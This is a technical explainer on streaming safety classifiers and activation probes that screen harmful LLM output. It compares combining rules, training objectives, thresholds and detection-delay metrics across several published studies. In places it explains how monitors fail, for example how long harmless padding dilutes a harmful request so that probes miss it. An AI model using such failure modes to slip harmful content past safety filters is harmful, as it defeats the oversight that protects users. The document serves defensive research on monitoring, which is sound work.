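(*g*ₜ₋₉*s*ₜ₋₉ + … + *g*ₜ*s*ₜ) / (*g*ₜ₋₉ + … + *g*ₜ)

and takes the highest value over the whole text. Tokens compete for weight only with their close neighbours, so adding more text elsewhere doesn't change a window's result.

### Spikes and sustained passages

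The best rule depends on how the harm is spread across the response. Suppose each response has 1,000 steps, one per token, and scores on harmless text are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The developer sets every rule's threshold so that it flags at most 0.1% of harmless responses. The table gives recall for three kinds of harmful response. The harm raises the scores of 16 consecutive tokens by 2 each in the first kind, one token's score by 6 in the second, and every score by 0.2 in the third.

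| Rule | Threshold | 16 tokens, +2 each | One token, +6 | All tokens, +0.2 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running maximum | 4.75 | 5% | 89% | 0.3% |
| Five flags in total | 3.18 | 12% | 0.7% | 2% |
| Two flags in a row | 3.09 | 23% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Four flags in a row | 1.85 | 53% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 16-token average | 1.19 | over 99% | under 1% | 2% |
| EMA with α = 0.118 | 1.19 | 99% | 3% | 3% |
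| Average of all 1,000 | 0.10 | 2% | 0.2% | over 99% |

The running maximum needs a threshold of 4.75, as in the previous section. Each token in the 16-token passage scores 2 on average, so it crosses the threshold only if chance adds at least 2.75, which happens 0.3% of the time. The probability that at least one of the 16 tokens crosses is about 5%.

Averaging 16 independent scores cuts the standard deviation to a quarter, because the noise partly cancels out. The threshold of 4.75 standard deviations therefore falls to 4.75 × 0.25 = 1.19, which is slightly stricter than necessary because neighbouring windows overlap. The harmful passage's signal doesn't cancel out, so the window that covers it still averages 2, more than three of the reduced standard deviations above the threshold.

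The same averaging makes the one-token spike harder to detect. The running maximum usually catches the spike because its score of 6 is well above the threshold of 4.75. The 16-token average rises by only 6/16 = 0.375 and stays far below its threshold of 1.19.

The running maximum is therefore best suited to harm that a single token reveals, such as the last missing ingredient in an otherwise innocent text. Windowed averages, and to a lesser degree runs of flags, suit sustained passages such as a set of instructions. The average over the whole response suits harm that is faint at every point but present throughout. Delay-*k* does modestly on the passage here because it adds up stray flags from all 1,000 tokens and therefore needs a high threshold. It does better than runs of flags when a classifier's flags have gaps.

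The window also has to be about as long as the harmful passage. Averaging over 4 tokens removes too little noise, and in a 64-token window, harmless text dilutes the passage. At either length, a single well-placed window has a 23% chance of crossing its threshold, compared with over 99% at 16 tokens. Several windows are well placed, though, so the chance that at least one crosses is higher than 23%. Developers don't know in advance how long harmful passages will be, and attackers can influence their length.

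At the start of a response, if the filter averages only the token scores available so far, the first value is a single noisy score, which exceeds 1.19 about 12% of the time. The developer therefore has to wait until the window is full or use a higher threshold for the first few tokens.

These figures depend on noise being independent from step to step, which it isn't in real step scores. In the ten-block example from the previous section, all 50 scores in a block are the same, so averaging 16 of them removes no noise, and if one crosses the threshold, the next almost always does too. Real classifiers fall between fully independent and identical scores. Averaging helps with errors that last for a token or two, but hardly helps when a classifier misjudges a whole paragraph.

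*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* reports that, even with smoothed scores, its baseline probes relied heavily on technical keywords and failed to distinguish discussion of game strategy from real harmful intent. If such keywords appear in every sentence, the error persists and the average score is high too.

### When averaging works

McKenzie and colleagues compared six rules on a different task. They trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, to recognise conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. Each probe classified each complete text once, and no text was longer than 4,000 tokens.

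The attention-weighted average, the average that favours high scores and the plain mean did best. The last token's score consistently did poorly. The maximum and the maximum of 40-token averages nearly matched the best probes on medical data, but not elsewhere. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes of a conversation usually depend on all of it, while in the medical data particular words may be enough to indicate them. They trained each probe with its own combining rule, so the results reflect training as well as the final combination. The comparison also provides little information about very strict thresholds. At a false positive rate of 1%, their best probe detected only 43% of the high-stakes conversations.

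Taking the mean of the step scores works well on this task, but it fails almost completely on texts hundreds of times longer.

### What happens on very long text

Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect cyber-attack requests from the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They wanted the probes to work on prompts of any length, but training on very long prompts is expensive because the activations don't fit in the chips' memory. So they trained nearly all their probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, then tested them on short and long prompts. For each design, they trained 100 probes from different random starting points and kept the one with the best validation result.

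The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, about as much text as ten novels. The researchers made them by adding code from related public projects before or after ordinary coding questions from the short test set. They made the long attacks similarly, placing a harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last project.

The table gives the results for seven probes. In "maximum per head", which the researchers call MultiMax, the probe adds up each head's highest score from anywhere in the prompt.

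| How the probe combines tokens | Short harmless flagged | Long harmless flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of linear scores | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
| Attention over the whole prompt | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% |
| EMA (α = 0.5), then maximum | 1.01% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% |
| Maximum per head | 0.3% | 7.76% | 15.31% | 0.4% |
| Maximum per head, 20 heads | 1.12% | 82.14% | 9.51% | 0.0% |
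| Attention in ten-token windows, then maximum | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% |
| Attention over the whole prompt, trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 1.34% |

The probes have similar error rates on short prompts. They flag around 1% of harmless prompts or fewer, and miss between 9% and 15% of attacks. A developer couldn't tell from these two error rates that some of the probes are useless on long prompts, or that they fail in opposite ways.

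The mean and the whole-prompt attention probe suffer from dilution, where a large amount of harmless text outweighs a short harmful passage. Suppose a harmful request of 1,000 tokens has an average logit of 5, and the code around it has an average of −3. In a prompt of 2,000 tokens, half of it code, the overall average is 1, and a probe with a threshold of 0 flags it. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is −2.99, almost the same as for the code alone, so the probe misses it. The mean-based probe has a false positive rate of only 0.5% on long prompts because it flags hardly any of them.

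Learned weights delay dilution but don't prevent it. Suppose an attack has 50 important tokens and the probe gives each one 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary token. The attack gets 98% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but only about 5% in a prompt of 900,000. In Kramár and colleagues' results, the attention probe trained on short prompts missed 87.88% of the long attacks and flagged none of the harmless long prompts, which contradicts their statement that attention probes overtrigger on long text.

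Taking the maximum score typically fails by overtriggering. More text can raise the highest score but never lower it, and 900,000 tokens of code very likely contain something that looks like an attack. The 20-head probe flagged 1.12% of short harmless prompts and 82.14% of long ones. If false positives were independent, about 150 short prompts would give an 82% chance of at least one. The EMA with α = 0.5 overtriggered too, as expected given its light smoothing. It also flagged 75.41% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, while the mean flagged 8.2%.

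Some of the difference between 7.76% and 82.14% may be due to chance rather than the number of heads, because results for some of the maximum-based designs varied widely between training runs.

The rule for combining tokens can change which errors a probe makes, even when the training method stays the same. Attention-trained probes missed 87.88% of long attacks and flagged no harmless long prompts when they combined tokens by attention. When the researchers used the maximum per head at inference instead, attention-trained probes missed no long attacks but flagged 43.97% of harmless long prompts.

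### Why a threshold for short text fails

Kramár and colleagues chose each probe's threshold by minimising a weighted error on validation data, which contained no long prompts. Such a threshold can be too low or too high for long prompts because the maximum and the mean respond differently to length.

The example with independent scores shows both effects. For the running maximum, a threshold of 4.75 flags 0.1% of harmless texts with 1,000 tokens, but 59% of those with 900,000 tokens, where the highest score is typically about 4.8. For the whole-response average, the threshold that flags 0.1% of harmless texts with 1,000 tokens is 0.10. At 900,000 tokens, the noise almost averages out, so harmless text practically never reaches 0.10. An attack reaches it only if it adds about 90,000 to the sum of the scores, which at +2 per token requires a harmful passage of 45,000 tokens.

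Part of the errors therefore comes from the threshold, not the combining rule. A higher threshold for long prompts would reduce the false positives of the maximum-based probes but also make them miss more attacks. A lower threshold would let the mean catch more attacks, but only if the tiny shift an attack causes is larger than the normal differences between codebases. Each published error rate is for a single threshold, so we can't tell from them how much changing the threshold would help.

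The probe with ten-token windows, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments, avoided both failures. It flagged 1.23% of harmless long prompts and missed 3.03% of long attacks, although its training included no long prompts. Windows protect against dilution because text outside a window doesn't affect its average. Their protection against overtriggering is less certain, because the highest windowed average also rises with prompt length, and a long prompt can have 900,000 windows. The low rate of false alarms here depends on how rarely ordinary code looks like an attack for several tokens in a row.

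The window may not fully explain this probe's results. When the researchers kept its training but used the maximum per head at inference, it still flagged 1.85% of harmless long prompts and missed 1.73% of long attacks. The published percentages fit a test set of 231 long attacks, so the difference between missing 3.03% and 1.73% is the difference between missing seven attacks and four. The choice of rule mattered more with 20 heads. The windowed version flagged 1.0% of harmless long prompts and missed 5.19% of long attacks, while the version using the maximum flagged 6.53% and missed none.

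Training on long prompts is another solution. The attention probe in the last row of the table missed only 1.34% of long attacks, even though it averages over the whole prompt like the probe that missed 87.88%. That training cost 22 times as much. Averaging therefore doesn't have to cause dilution, since a probe trained on long prompts can learn weights extreme enough to pick out a short request.

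This evidence is indirect for a filter on a model's output. The study scored prompts, which are complete before the probe has to decide, and every long attack contained a compact harmful request. Harm in a model's answer may be spread more thinly, and most answers are far shorter than 900,000 tokens. Averaging still dilutes high scores in outputs, and the maximum still grows with length, because both effects follow from arithmetic, but the error rates may be very different.

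### Classifiers with a memory

All these rules combine the classifier's scores, which leave out much of the information about the text. For example, a score of 0.6 for the name of a poison gas doesn't indicate whether the sentence is a warning. The monitored model's activations carry some of this context, and a classifier can also keep its own memory.

One version of *PGuard* keeps several exponential moving averages of the activations themselves, some changing quickly and some slowly, and compares them with the current token before scoring it. Another version uses a recurrent network, which updates a fixed-size memory at every token. Both update at every token even when they output a score only at every tenth. Their average F1 was 0.3 to 6.5 points out of 100 higher than that of a version that scores each token separately.

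Alfano and colleagues also use a recurrent network. Their probe monitors long sessions in which an AI agent writes code and runs commands. It still flags a session if any single step scores above a threshold, with separate thresholds for the user's requests and the model's own work.

With thresholds chosen so that it flagged at most 5% of difficult harmless sessions in the validation data, the probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, the longest of which had 1.02 million tokens. A probe that scored each token separately flagged 0.65%, and one that used attention over the whole session flagged 1.62%. An any-step rule can thus have a low false positive rate even when some texts are extremely long. Unlike most of the Gemini probes, these were trained on long sessions, with a median length of about 19,000 tokens and a maximum of 221,000.

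Among sessions of more than 128,000 tokens, the recurrent probe flagged fewer harmless ones than the other two probes, but there were too few such sessions to measure small differences. In a separate test on synthetic sessions, every method became worse at telling harmful passages from harmless ones as the preceding text grew longer. Alfano and colleagues caution that the later passages also differed in content, so length may not be the only cause.

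## Training a classifier to judge unfinished text

The scores that a combining rule uses depend on how the classifier was trained. Training a streaming classifier is awkward because developers usually have only one label per response. That label describes the finished text, but the classifier has to score every prefix (the text up to a given token), which means 500 scores for a 500-token response.

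### Training on complete responses

The easiest approach is to train a classifier on complete responses and then run it on partial ones. Li and colleagues tried this with language models of several sizes on FineHarm, their dataset of 29,000 prompts and responses. The largest model wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless responses when it read each one whole, and 36.8% when it judged the text again after every token. Recall rose only from 92% to 98%. In the token-by-token test, a response counted as harmful once a set number of tokens had been flagged. Li and colleagues chose the number from one to ten that worked best on validation data, so requiring more flagged tokens within that range would probably not have helped much.

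Training on the last token's score alone has a similar weakness. In *Kelp*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a version of their activation-based classifier this way. On responses to the WildGuard prompts, its F1 was 0.84 when only the last token's score counted, but 0.51 when any token could trigger a flag. The training had not constrained the scores of earlier tokens. On responses to the S-Eval prompts, however, the two figures were almost equal, at about 0.90.

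The developer can instead train on every prefix and give each one the whole response's label, but this makes many of the labels wrong. In FineHarm, a language model judged only about 46% of the sentences in harmful responses to be harmful.

### Two responses with the same opening

Suppose two training responses both begin with advice to put on gloves and open a window. One goes on to explain how to clean a bathroom, the other how to make a poison gas. The classifier has to give the shared opening the same score *q* in both, because the text is identical. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is −log *q* for a harmful label and −log(1 − *q*) for a harmless one, so the opening's total loss is

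−log *q* − log(1 − *q*)

This is lowest at *q* = 0.5. Training therefore pushes the classifier towards a score of 50% for an entirely harmless opening, as Cunningham and colleagues point out. With a threshold of 0.5, a little noise in the score is enough to make the classifier stop the bathroom advice.

The loss is lowest when the score for a response's opening equals the share of training responses with that opening that turn out to be harmful. That score is accurate for the training set, but it is far too high for real traffic if half of the training responses are harmful and only 1 in 10,000 real ones is.

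Raising the threshold to 0.8 prevents false positives on shared openings that score 0.5, but some score higher. An opening that begins nine harmful training responses for every harmless one gets a score of 0.9, even if it contains only safety advice. A threshold above 0.9 prevents that false positive, but it also misses every harmful response whose score peaks at 0.85.

### Training on the running maximum

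The first version of Anthropic's classifiers, from January 2025, copied the response's label to every prefix. Sharma and colleagues minimised

sum of CE(*y*, *p*ₜ) over all tokens *t*

where *y* is the label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), *p*ₜ is the predicted probability of harm at token *t*, and CE is the cross-entropy. They added the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, to limit overfitting. To make training resemble streaming, they gradually replaced the current score *s*ₜ with the running maximum:

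*p*ₜ = (1 − ω) × *s*ₜ + ω × max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₜ)

The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training. Sharma and colleagues report that training on the maximum improved performance. Using the maximum from the start can make training unstable, because it corrects only the highest-scoring token.

A simple case shows how the maximum helps with shared openings. Suppose the bathroom and poison responses each have 500 tokens and share the first 50, and the classifier scores everything after the opening correctly. With ω at 0, the opening adds 50 terms to the loss for each response, so the best score is still 0.5. With ω at 1, a score of *q* in the opening remains the running maximum for all 500 tokens of the harmless response, but only for the first 50 tokens of the harmful one. The part of the loss that depends on *q* becomes

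−50 log *q* − 500 log(1 − *q*)

which is lowest at *q* = 50/550, or about 0.09. A false alarm now costs as much in training as it does in a real filter, where it spoils the rest of the response. The method helps less when harm starts late. If the responses share 400 of their 500 tokens, the best score for the opening is 400/900, or 0.44.

### Weighting the loss towards high scores

For the probe in their newer system, from January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues dropped the running maximum. Besides averaging the logits over 16 tokens, they give each window a weight that depends on its own score:

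loss = sum of *w*ₜ × CE(*y*, σ(*z*ₜ)) over all windows

*w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ/τ) / (sum of exp(*z*/τ) over all windows)

Here *z*ₜ is the average logit of the window that ends at token *t*. The weighting is a softmax with temperature τ. It works like the average that favours high scores in the previous section, but applies to the losses instead of the scores. Cunningham and colleagues used τ = 1.

Suppose a harmful response has 400 windows of harmless opening with a logit of −3, followed by 100 harmful windows with a logit of 3. The opening would get 80% of the weight if all windows counted equally, but softmax weighting gives it about 1%, so the probe can give the opening a low score with almost no increase in loss. In a harmless response, the same weighting penalizes false alarms heavily, because a single window at 3 among 499 at −3 gets 45% of the weight.

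The weights have to favour high scores rather than confident scores in either direction. Otherwise, a confident "harmless" score on the opening of a harmful response would count heavily as an error. The weights are also relative, so if every window in a harmful response has a negative logit, the least negative windows get most of the weight and training still raises their scores.

Cunningham and colleagues tested averaging and softmax weights, separately and together, on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract dangerous information. They set each probe's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of the real chatbot conversations in WildChat. Either change alone reduced the share of attacks that got through, and the two together reduced it most, to about 1.4%. The combination also beat training on the running maximum, with or without the gradual transition. Averaging over a window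 of around 16 tokens worked best, and much shorter or longer windows did worse.

All the probes had the same refusal rate, so the differences between them come from training, not from stricter or looser thresholds. But the shared rate applies only to WildChat, and the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate language models used as classifiers.

### Labelling individual tokens

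Another solution is to label the harmful parts of a response. For FineHarm, Li and colleagues had a language model label each sentence, then discarded responses whose sentence labels contradicted the overall label. To label individual words, they first tried asking a strong language model, and comparing the word probabilities of a safety-trained model with those of an uncensored one. Neither method gave reasonable labels, so they marked the meaning-carrying words in harmful sentences as harmful. This is crude because it also marks harmless words, such as "bowl" in an instruction to mix two chemicals in a bowl.

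They trained their classifier on the token labels and the response labels together, with an extra term that links the two:

−log(1 − *h* + *h* × *m*)

where *h* is the score for the whole response and *m* is the highest token score. The term is large when the response looks harmful but none of its tokens do. The largest version of this classifier wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless responses while checking every token, compared with 36.8% for the classifier trained on complete responses, and its recall was 97%.

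Removing the linking term lowered the false positive rate to 0.7% and recall to 92%. The full version has the better F1 on FineHarm, where nearly half the responses are harmful. But if only 1 response in 1,000 were harmful, precision would be about 4% with the term and 11% without it. In a smaller version of the classifier, the term improved both error rates.

Several teams use less detailed labels. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes looking for the first harmful token by generating continuations from each prefix and checking how many are unsafe. Yu and colleagues train first on complete conversations and then on prefixes that end at a sentence, focusing on where harm first appears. *NExT-Guard* avoids this kind of training, on the grounds that token labels are expensive and lead to overfitting. Instead, it looks for signs of risk in features that another network has already extracted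 from a language model's activations.

Li, Wu and colleagues replace token labels with an assumption about how harm develops. They train the classifier Kelp to treat the first ten tokens as harmless and to match the response's label on the last ten. In between, the loss penalises scores that change often or fall. This raised Kelp's F1 under the any-step rule from 0.51 to 0.83 on WildGuard. On the same test, the loss lowered the F1 of a simpler classifier without a memory from 0.50 to 0.41.

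Wei and colleagues let the classifier improve its own labels. In the first of five rounds of training, every token of a harmful response has a target score of 1. After that, the target is

β + (1 − β) × *c*ₜ

where *c*ₜ is the share of the score's total rise that had happened by token *t* in the previous round. Over the rounds, β falls from 1 to 0. If 70% of the rise came before token 200, the target at token 200 ends up at 0.7. The targets for harmless responses stay at 0.

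This allowed a direct test of copied labels. Wei and colleagues trained the same classifier with each kind of target and applied the any-step rule with a threshold of 0.5:

| Training targets | Harmless responses flagged | Harmful responses missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied labels | 137 | 10 | 79% | 98% |
| Refined targets | 38 | 31 | 93% | 94% |

The precision and recall figures follow from the published error counts and F1 scores, which imply 533 harmful responses. Misses tripled, so part of the change may be achievable with copied labels and a higher threshold. F1 rose from 87.7 to 93.6 under the any-step rule, but only from 92.7 to 93.7 for the last token's score. Copied labels therefore lowered F1 mainly through scores earlier in the response, as expected from the shared-opening argument.

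If a classifier's score first rises at a harmless technical term in a harmful response, this method's targets for the next round reinforce that mistake. Only harmless responses that contain the same term can correct it.

### Forecasting how the text will continue

Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, train a classifier called StreamGuard to estimate where a partial response is heading. For each prefix they generate *M* continuations, have a safety classifier score every completed text from 0 to 1, and use the average as the target:

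target = (*O*₁ + … + *O*ₘ) / *M*

where *O*₁ to *O*ₘ are the scores. They use 16 continuations, four from each of four language models. A prefix such as "The" gets a low target even if the original response turned out to be harmful. The first words of a set of bomb-making instructions get a high target before any actual instruction appears. For the complete response, the target is the original label.

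StreamGuard's target is close to the probability that a given opening leads to harm, which cross-entropy also estimates from copied labels. But an opening of more than a few words rarely occurs twice in a training set, so copied labels usually give only one outcome per opening, while StreamGuard's method gives 16. The result depends on which models write the continuations, because frequent refusals make dangerous openings look safe and too few make ordinary openings look dangerous. Kavumba and colleagues mix several models partly for this reason.

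They also tried using the highest or lowest continuation score instead of the average. The table gives the share of harmful responses missed on one test set and the share of harmless responses flagged on another, where the responses are worded like unsafe text. The filter flagged a response after two unsafe tokens in a row.

| Target | Harmful missed | Harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the scores | 4.9% | 4.5% |
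| Highest score | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| Lowest score | 8.6% | 4.1% |

Training on the highest score acts much like lowering the threshold, and training on the lowest acts much like raising it. On its strict setting, the largest streaming Qwen3Guard model missed 7.9% of the harmful responses and flagged 4.6% of the harmless ones. StreamGuard caught more of the harmful responses with almost the same false positive rate, but it also started from a different language model and used different training data, so forecasting may not explain the whole difference.

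### Technical terms in harmless text

The softmax-weighted loss concentrates on a few high-scoring windows, so a probe trained with it can flag harmless text that contains alarming words. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, by researchers from University College London, Virginia Tech and Anthropic, gives the example of a novelist who asks whether "Neo-Ebola" is a believable name for a fictional disease. A probe trained with this loss flagged the question. Anthropic's training data already included a lot of harmless scientific text, so the researchers think the loss partly caused the error.

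Their alternative, Top-K pooling, takes the *K* windows with the highest average logits and averages those again:

*z* = (sum of the *K* highest *z*ₜ) / *K*

Training then applies cross-entropy to this one number. The loss is low only if the eight highest-scoring windows (*K* = 8) have a high average for a harmful response and a low average for a harmless one. The harmless opening of a harmful response usually isn't among those eight windows, so it can keep a low score. Setting *K* to 8 worked better than 4 or 16.

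However, each 16-token window starts one token after the previous one, so a single extreme token falls within 16 windows and can by itself raise all eight of the highest window scores. Top-K pooling stops one window from dominating, but it doesn't guarantee that the evidence comes from separate parts of the text.

The second change is a penalty on uneven scores. It gives each window a weight *p*ₜ = σ(*z*ₜ/2), so suspicious windows count more, and computes the weighted variance:

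penalty = (sum of *p*ₜ × (*z*ₜ − μ)²) / (sum of *p*ₜ)

where μ is the weighted average of the logits. The penalty is zero when all windows have the same score and grows when a few stand out. The researchers multiply it by 0.01 and add it to the loss for harmless examples only. A harmful conversation can legitimately have separate peaks, such as a request and a later follow-up, and smoothing those away would remove real evidence.

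The probes were trained on three open language models. In the chemical weapons test, the harmful examples came from Anthropic's earlier attack exercises, and the 3,127 harmless ones came from chemistry conversations, exam questions and other scientific datasets. The table gives the average log-space AUROC, a version of AUROC that emphasizes low false positive rates, with standard deviations.

| Training method | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 | Gemma 2 |
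|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax-weighted loss | 78.93 ± 1.06 | 73.45 ± 0.96 | 76.41 ± 0.23 |
| Top-K pooling | 80.96 ± 2.83 | 75.52 ± 0.94 | 77.60 ± 1.16 |
| Top-K, penalty on harmless examples | 81.68 ± 2.56 | 76.22 ± 0.32 | 78.14 ± 0.90 |
| Top-K, penalty on all examples | 80.95 ± 2.37 | 74.69 ± 0.11 | 76.95 ± 0.51 |

The evidence for the complete method is stronger on Qwen3 and Gemma 2, where its range does not overlap with that of the softmax-weighted loss. On Llama 3.1, the ranges overlap, and the total gain of 2.75 points is barely larger than one standard deviation of the complete method. The penalty's own contribution is uncertain. It improves Top-K pooling on every model, but only by 0.5 to 0.7 points, which is less than one standard deviation of Top-K pooling.

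The gains were much larger on biological weapons. With Llama 3.1, log-space AUROC rose from 65.35 to 78.83 with Top-K pooling, and to 82.15 when the penalty was added, but the researchers give no standard deviations for these figures. They also report a 35.55% improvement in recall at a false positive rate of 1%. This is probably in percentage points, because the 16.80% improvement in log-space AUROC that they report in the same sentence is exactly 82.15 minus 65.35. The relative gain in AUROC would be about 26%.

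Most of the improvement on biology came from one of the two test sets, a private collection of biological conversations. The published averages imply that Gemma 2 gained about 27 points on this set with the complete method, but only 1 point on the other set, which combines known attacks with ordinary chats. Qwen3 gained about 32 points on the private set and 7 on the other. This fits the researchers' explanation, since harmless biology conversations contain far more alarming terms than ordinary chats do. However, outsiders can't check what the private set contains.

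The researchers also wrote 448 plainly innocent prompts based on a list of 64 alarming terms, such as crossword clues and spelling corrections. Every probe and a fine-tuned language model did worse on these prompts than on the main biology tests. The new method still beat the softmax-weighted loss by 1.5 AUROC points on Llama 3.1 and 2.7 on Qwen3.

### What a higher threshold cannot fix

Raising the threshold doesn't change which of two responses has the higher score, so under the any-step rule it can't separate the harmless advice on bleach from the coded poison recipe. If training on more harmless text about household chemicals lowered the bleach advice's highest score from 0.64 to 0.40, a threshold of 0.5 would separate them.

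Training that lowers every score without changing their order does not help, because the developer could get the same result by moving the threshold. To tell this apart from a real improvement, an evaluator has to compare classifiers at the same false positive rate. The biology result passes this test. On Llama 3.1, recall at a 1% false positive rate apparently rose by more than 35 points. Ordinary AUROC barely reflects the improvement, rising only from 97.4 to 98.2.

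No training method can teach a classifier to distinguish two responses while everything it reads is identical. The classifier has to wait for more text or stop both. Reading the user's prompt as well as the output can help, because someone asking about bathrooms and someone asking about poison gas have probably written different prompts.

The paper on Top-K pooling reports that its probe still performs worse on long professional conversations full of technical terms. The method relies on high scores being isolated in harmless text and sustained in harmful text. When two biologists discuss a pathogen for an hour, nearly every window contains suspicious terms, and the steady high scores can look like those from someone planning an attack.

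## Measuring recall when the timing of detection matters

Recall counts a harmful response as caught whether the filter flags it at the first sentence or the last word. This is fine when the filter checks each complete response before the user sees it. With a streaming filter, a late flag may come after the user has read everything they wanted.

### What counts as a catch

Recall can measure how often a filter flags a harmful response at any point, before the harmful passage begins, or before the user sees any of that passage. Suppose the harmful instructions fill tokens 200 to 260 of a 500-token response. A flag at token 190 counts as a catch under all three definitions, while a flag at token 450 normally counts only under the first. A flag at token 210 comes after the harmful passage begins, but if the system displays text 20 tokens late, the user has not yet seen any of it, so the flag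 counts under the first and third definitions.

Cunningham and colleagues used the first meaning when they tested probes on about 7,000 attack exchanges. They judged how harmful each response was as a whole, and counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point. They note that this may underestimate how many attacks succeed.

Kavumba and colleagues distinguish timely flags from late ones. Their test set has 813 harmful responses, each labeled with the sentence where the harm first appears. A flag counts as on time if it comes before that sentence ends, since such sentences often start with neutral words.

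| Classifier | On time | Late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters, strict setting | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% |
| StreamGuard, 8 billion | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| The same, trained on the lowest continuation score | 82.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% |
| StreamGuard, 1 billion, built on Llama 3 | 92.9% | 1.6% | 5.5% |
| StreamGuard, 1 billion, built on Gemma 3 | 92.3% | 4.2% | 3.5% |

Training on the lowest continuation score, rather than the average, reduced ordinary recall by about 4 points and on-time recall by 10. The small version built on Gemma 3 had 2 points higher ordinary recall than the other small version, but its on-time recall was no higher.

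The labelled sentence is the first one in 91% of these responses, so the test provides little information about harm that begins halfway through a long answer.

A flag can also come too early, in reaction to an innocent term, and recall still counts it as correct. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* uses a stricter measure, the share of responses whose first flag falls inside the labelled sentence, and reports nearly 86%. For *NExT-Guard*, annotators marked the harmful tokens in 300 responses. Two classifiers trained on token labels, Qwen3Guard's streaming version and the one from Li and colleagues, tended to stop the text before the first marked token. *NExT-Guard* attributes this to overreaction to keywords. Some of these flags could also be good forecasts, because the opening of a set of instructions often makes clear what will follow. An evaluator can distinguish overreaction from good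 forecasting by checking how often the classifier flags harmless responses with similar openings.

### Detection delay

Detection delay is how much of a harmful response the model has produced when the filter flags it. Some researchers count from the start of the response, and others from the start of the harm. The second is more informative when harm begins late, but it requires labels for where the harm begins.

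Averaging the delay is harder than it looks, because a missed response has no delay. Yu and colleagues average over detected responses only, which makes a filter look faster if it misses the difficult cases. Here are two made-up filters, each tested on 100 harmful responses of 20 sentences:

| | Flagged at sentence 1 | Flagged at sentence 6 | Missed | Mean delay if detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
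| Filter A | 60 | 0 | 40 | 1.0 sentences |
| Filter B | 60 | 30 | 10 | 2.7 sentences |

Filter B catches everything that filter A catches, just as early, and 30 more responses. Its mean delay is almost three times as long because the mean includes only caught responses, and filter B catches those 30 later than the rest. For the same reason, raising a filter's threshold can shorten its mean delay, if the responses it used to catch latest become misses.

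One remedy is to count a miss as the full length of the response, which gives 8.6 sentences for filter A and 4.4 for filter B. Another is to report the share of *all* harmful responses flagged within the first few sentences, which Yu and colleagues report as Detection@K. Filter A flags 60% within six sentences, and filter B flags 90%.

Delay also depends on the threshold. *Run One, Get Two* (2026) compares a classifier called ToRA with two others on 813 harmful responses, with each threshold set to meet a limit on false positives:

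| Classifier | Recall at 5% false positives | Median delay at 5% | Median delay at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToRA | 83.6% | 5 tokens | 8.3 tokens |
| Qwen3Guard, streaming | 84.7% | 7 tokens | 17 tokens |
| SingProbe | 71.8% | 7 tokens | 12 tokens |

Reducing the limit from 5% to 1% more than doubled Qwen3Guard's delay. Part of its disadvantage may come from its decision rule, which requires two unsafe tokens in a row, while ToRA needs only one. This requirement adds one token to the delay if the scores stay high, but more if they fluctuate.

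In a pilot run, the researchers trained ToRA without labels for where harm begins. Recall at 5% false positives was 85.0%, about the same as with the labels, but the median delay rose from 5 tokens to 25. Comparing the two versions by recall alone would have missed this benefit of the labels.

### Holding text back

A provider can compensate for a slow filter by delaying the display of text. If the system holds back the latest *B* tokens, the user has seen only the first *f* − *B* tokens when the filter raises a flag at token *f*. The user sees none of a harmful passage if the filter flags it within *B* tokens of its start.

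If the model writes 50 tokens per second, a 20-token buffer delays the first word by 0.4 seconds, and a 128-token buffer delays it by about 2.6 seconds. After that, the text appears at its normal speed. A buffer also makes slower decision rules more attractive, because a rule that needs ten more tokens to reach a reliable decision doesn't expose the user to any more harmful text if the buffer covers those tokens.

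The filter's own computation also takes time. Yu and colleagues calculated this delay for SentGuard, their sentence-level filter, which takes 36 milliseconds per check. Their average response has 160 tokens in 16 chunks. If the model pauses for every check, the response takes 16 × 36 = 576 milliseconds longer. If the model writes the next chunk during each check, only the last check adds time, so the delay is 36 milliseconds. The delay grows if the model writes chunks faster than the filter can check them. This happens at 320 tokens per second, where the added time rises to about 100 milliseconds.

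These figures measure when the response finishes, not when it starts to appear. At 40 tokens per second, the first ten-token chunk takes 250 milliseconds to write and 36 to check, so its text appears after 286 milliseconds. An unfiltered model would show its first token after 25 milliseconds.

### Two early-detection results

Li and colleagues report that their classifier, the Streaming Content Monitor, reaches a macro F1 above 0.95 after processing 18% of a response on average. Macro F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for recognising harmful responses and one for harmless ones. The classifier stopped about half of the harmful responses within the first 10% of their tokens, and over 80% within the first 30%.

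The 18% applies to harmful responses, since the filter has to read a harmless one to the end before passing it. Harmful responses in this dataset average about 416 words, so 18% is roughly 75 words. Without a buffer, the user gets to read those words. *NExT-Guard* found that the classifier tends to stop before the marked harm, which suggests that those words often contain nothing dangerous.

Stopping early benefits users, who see less harmful text, but it saves little computation in practice. If 1 response in 1,000 is harmful and the filter stops it after 18% of its tokens, the total number of tokens the model writes falls by less than 0.1%.

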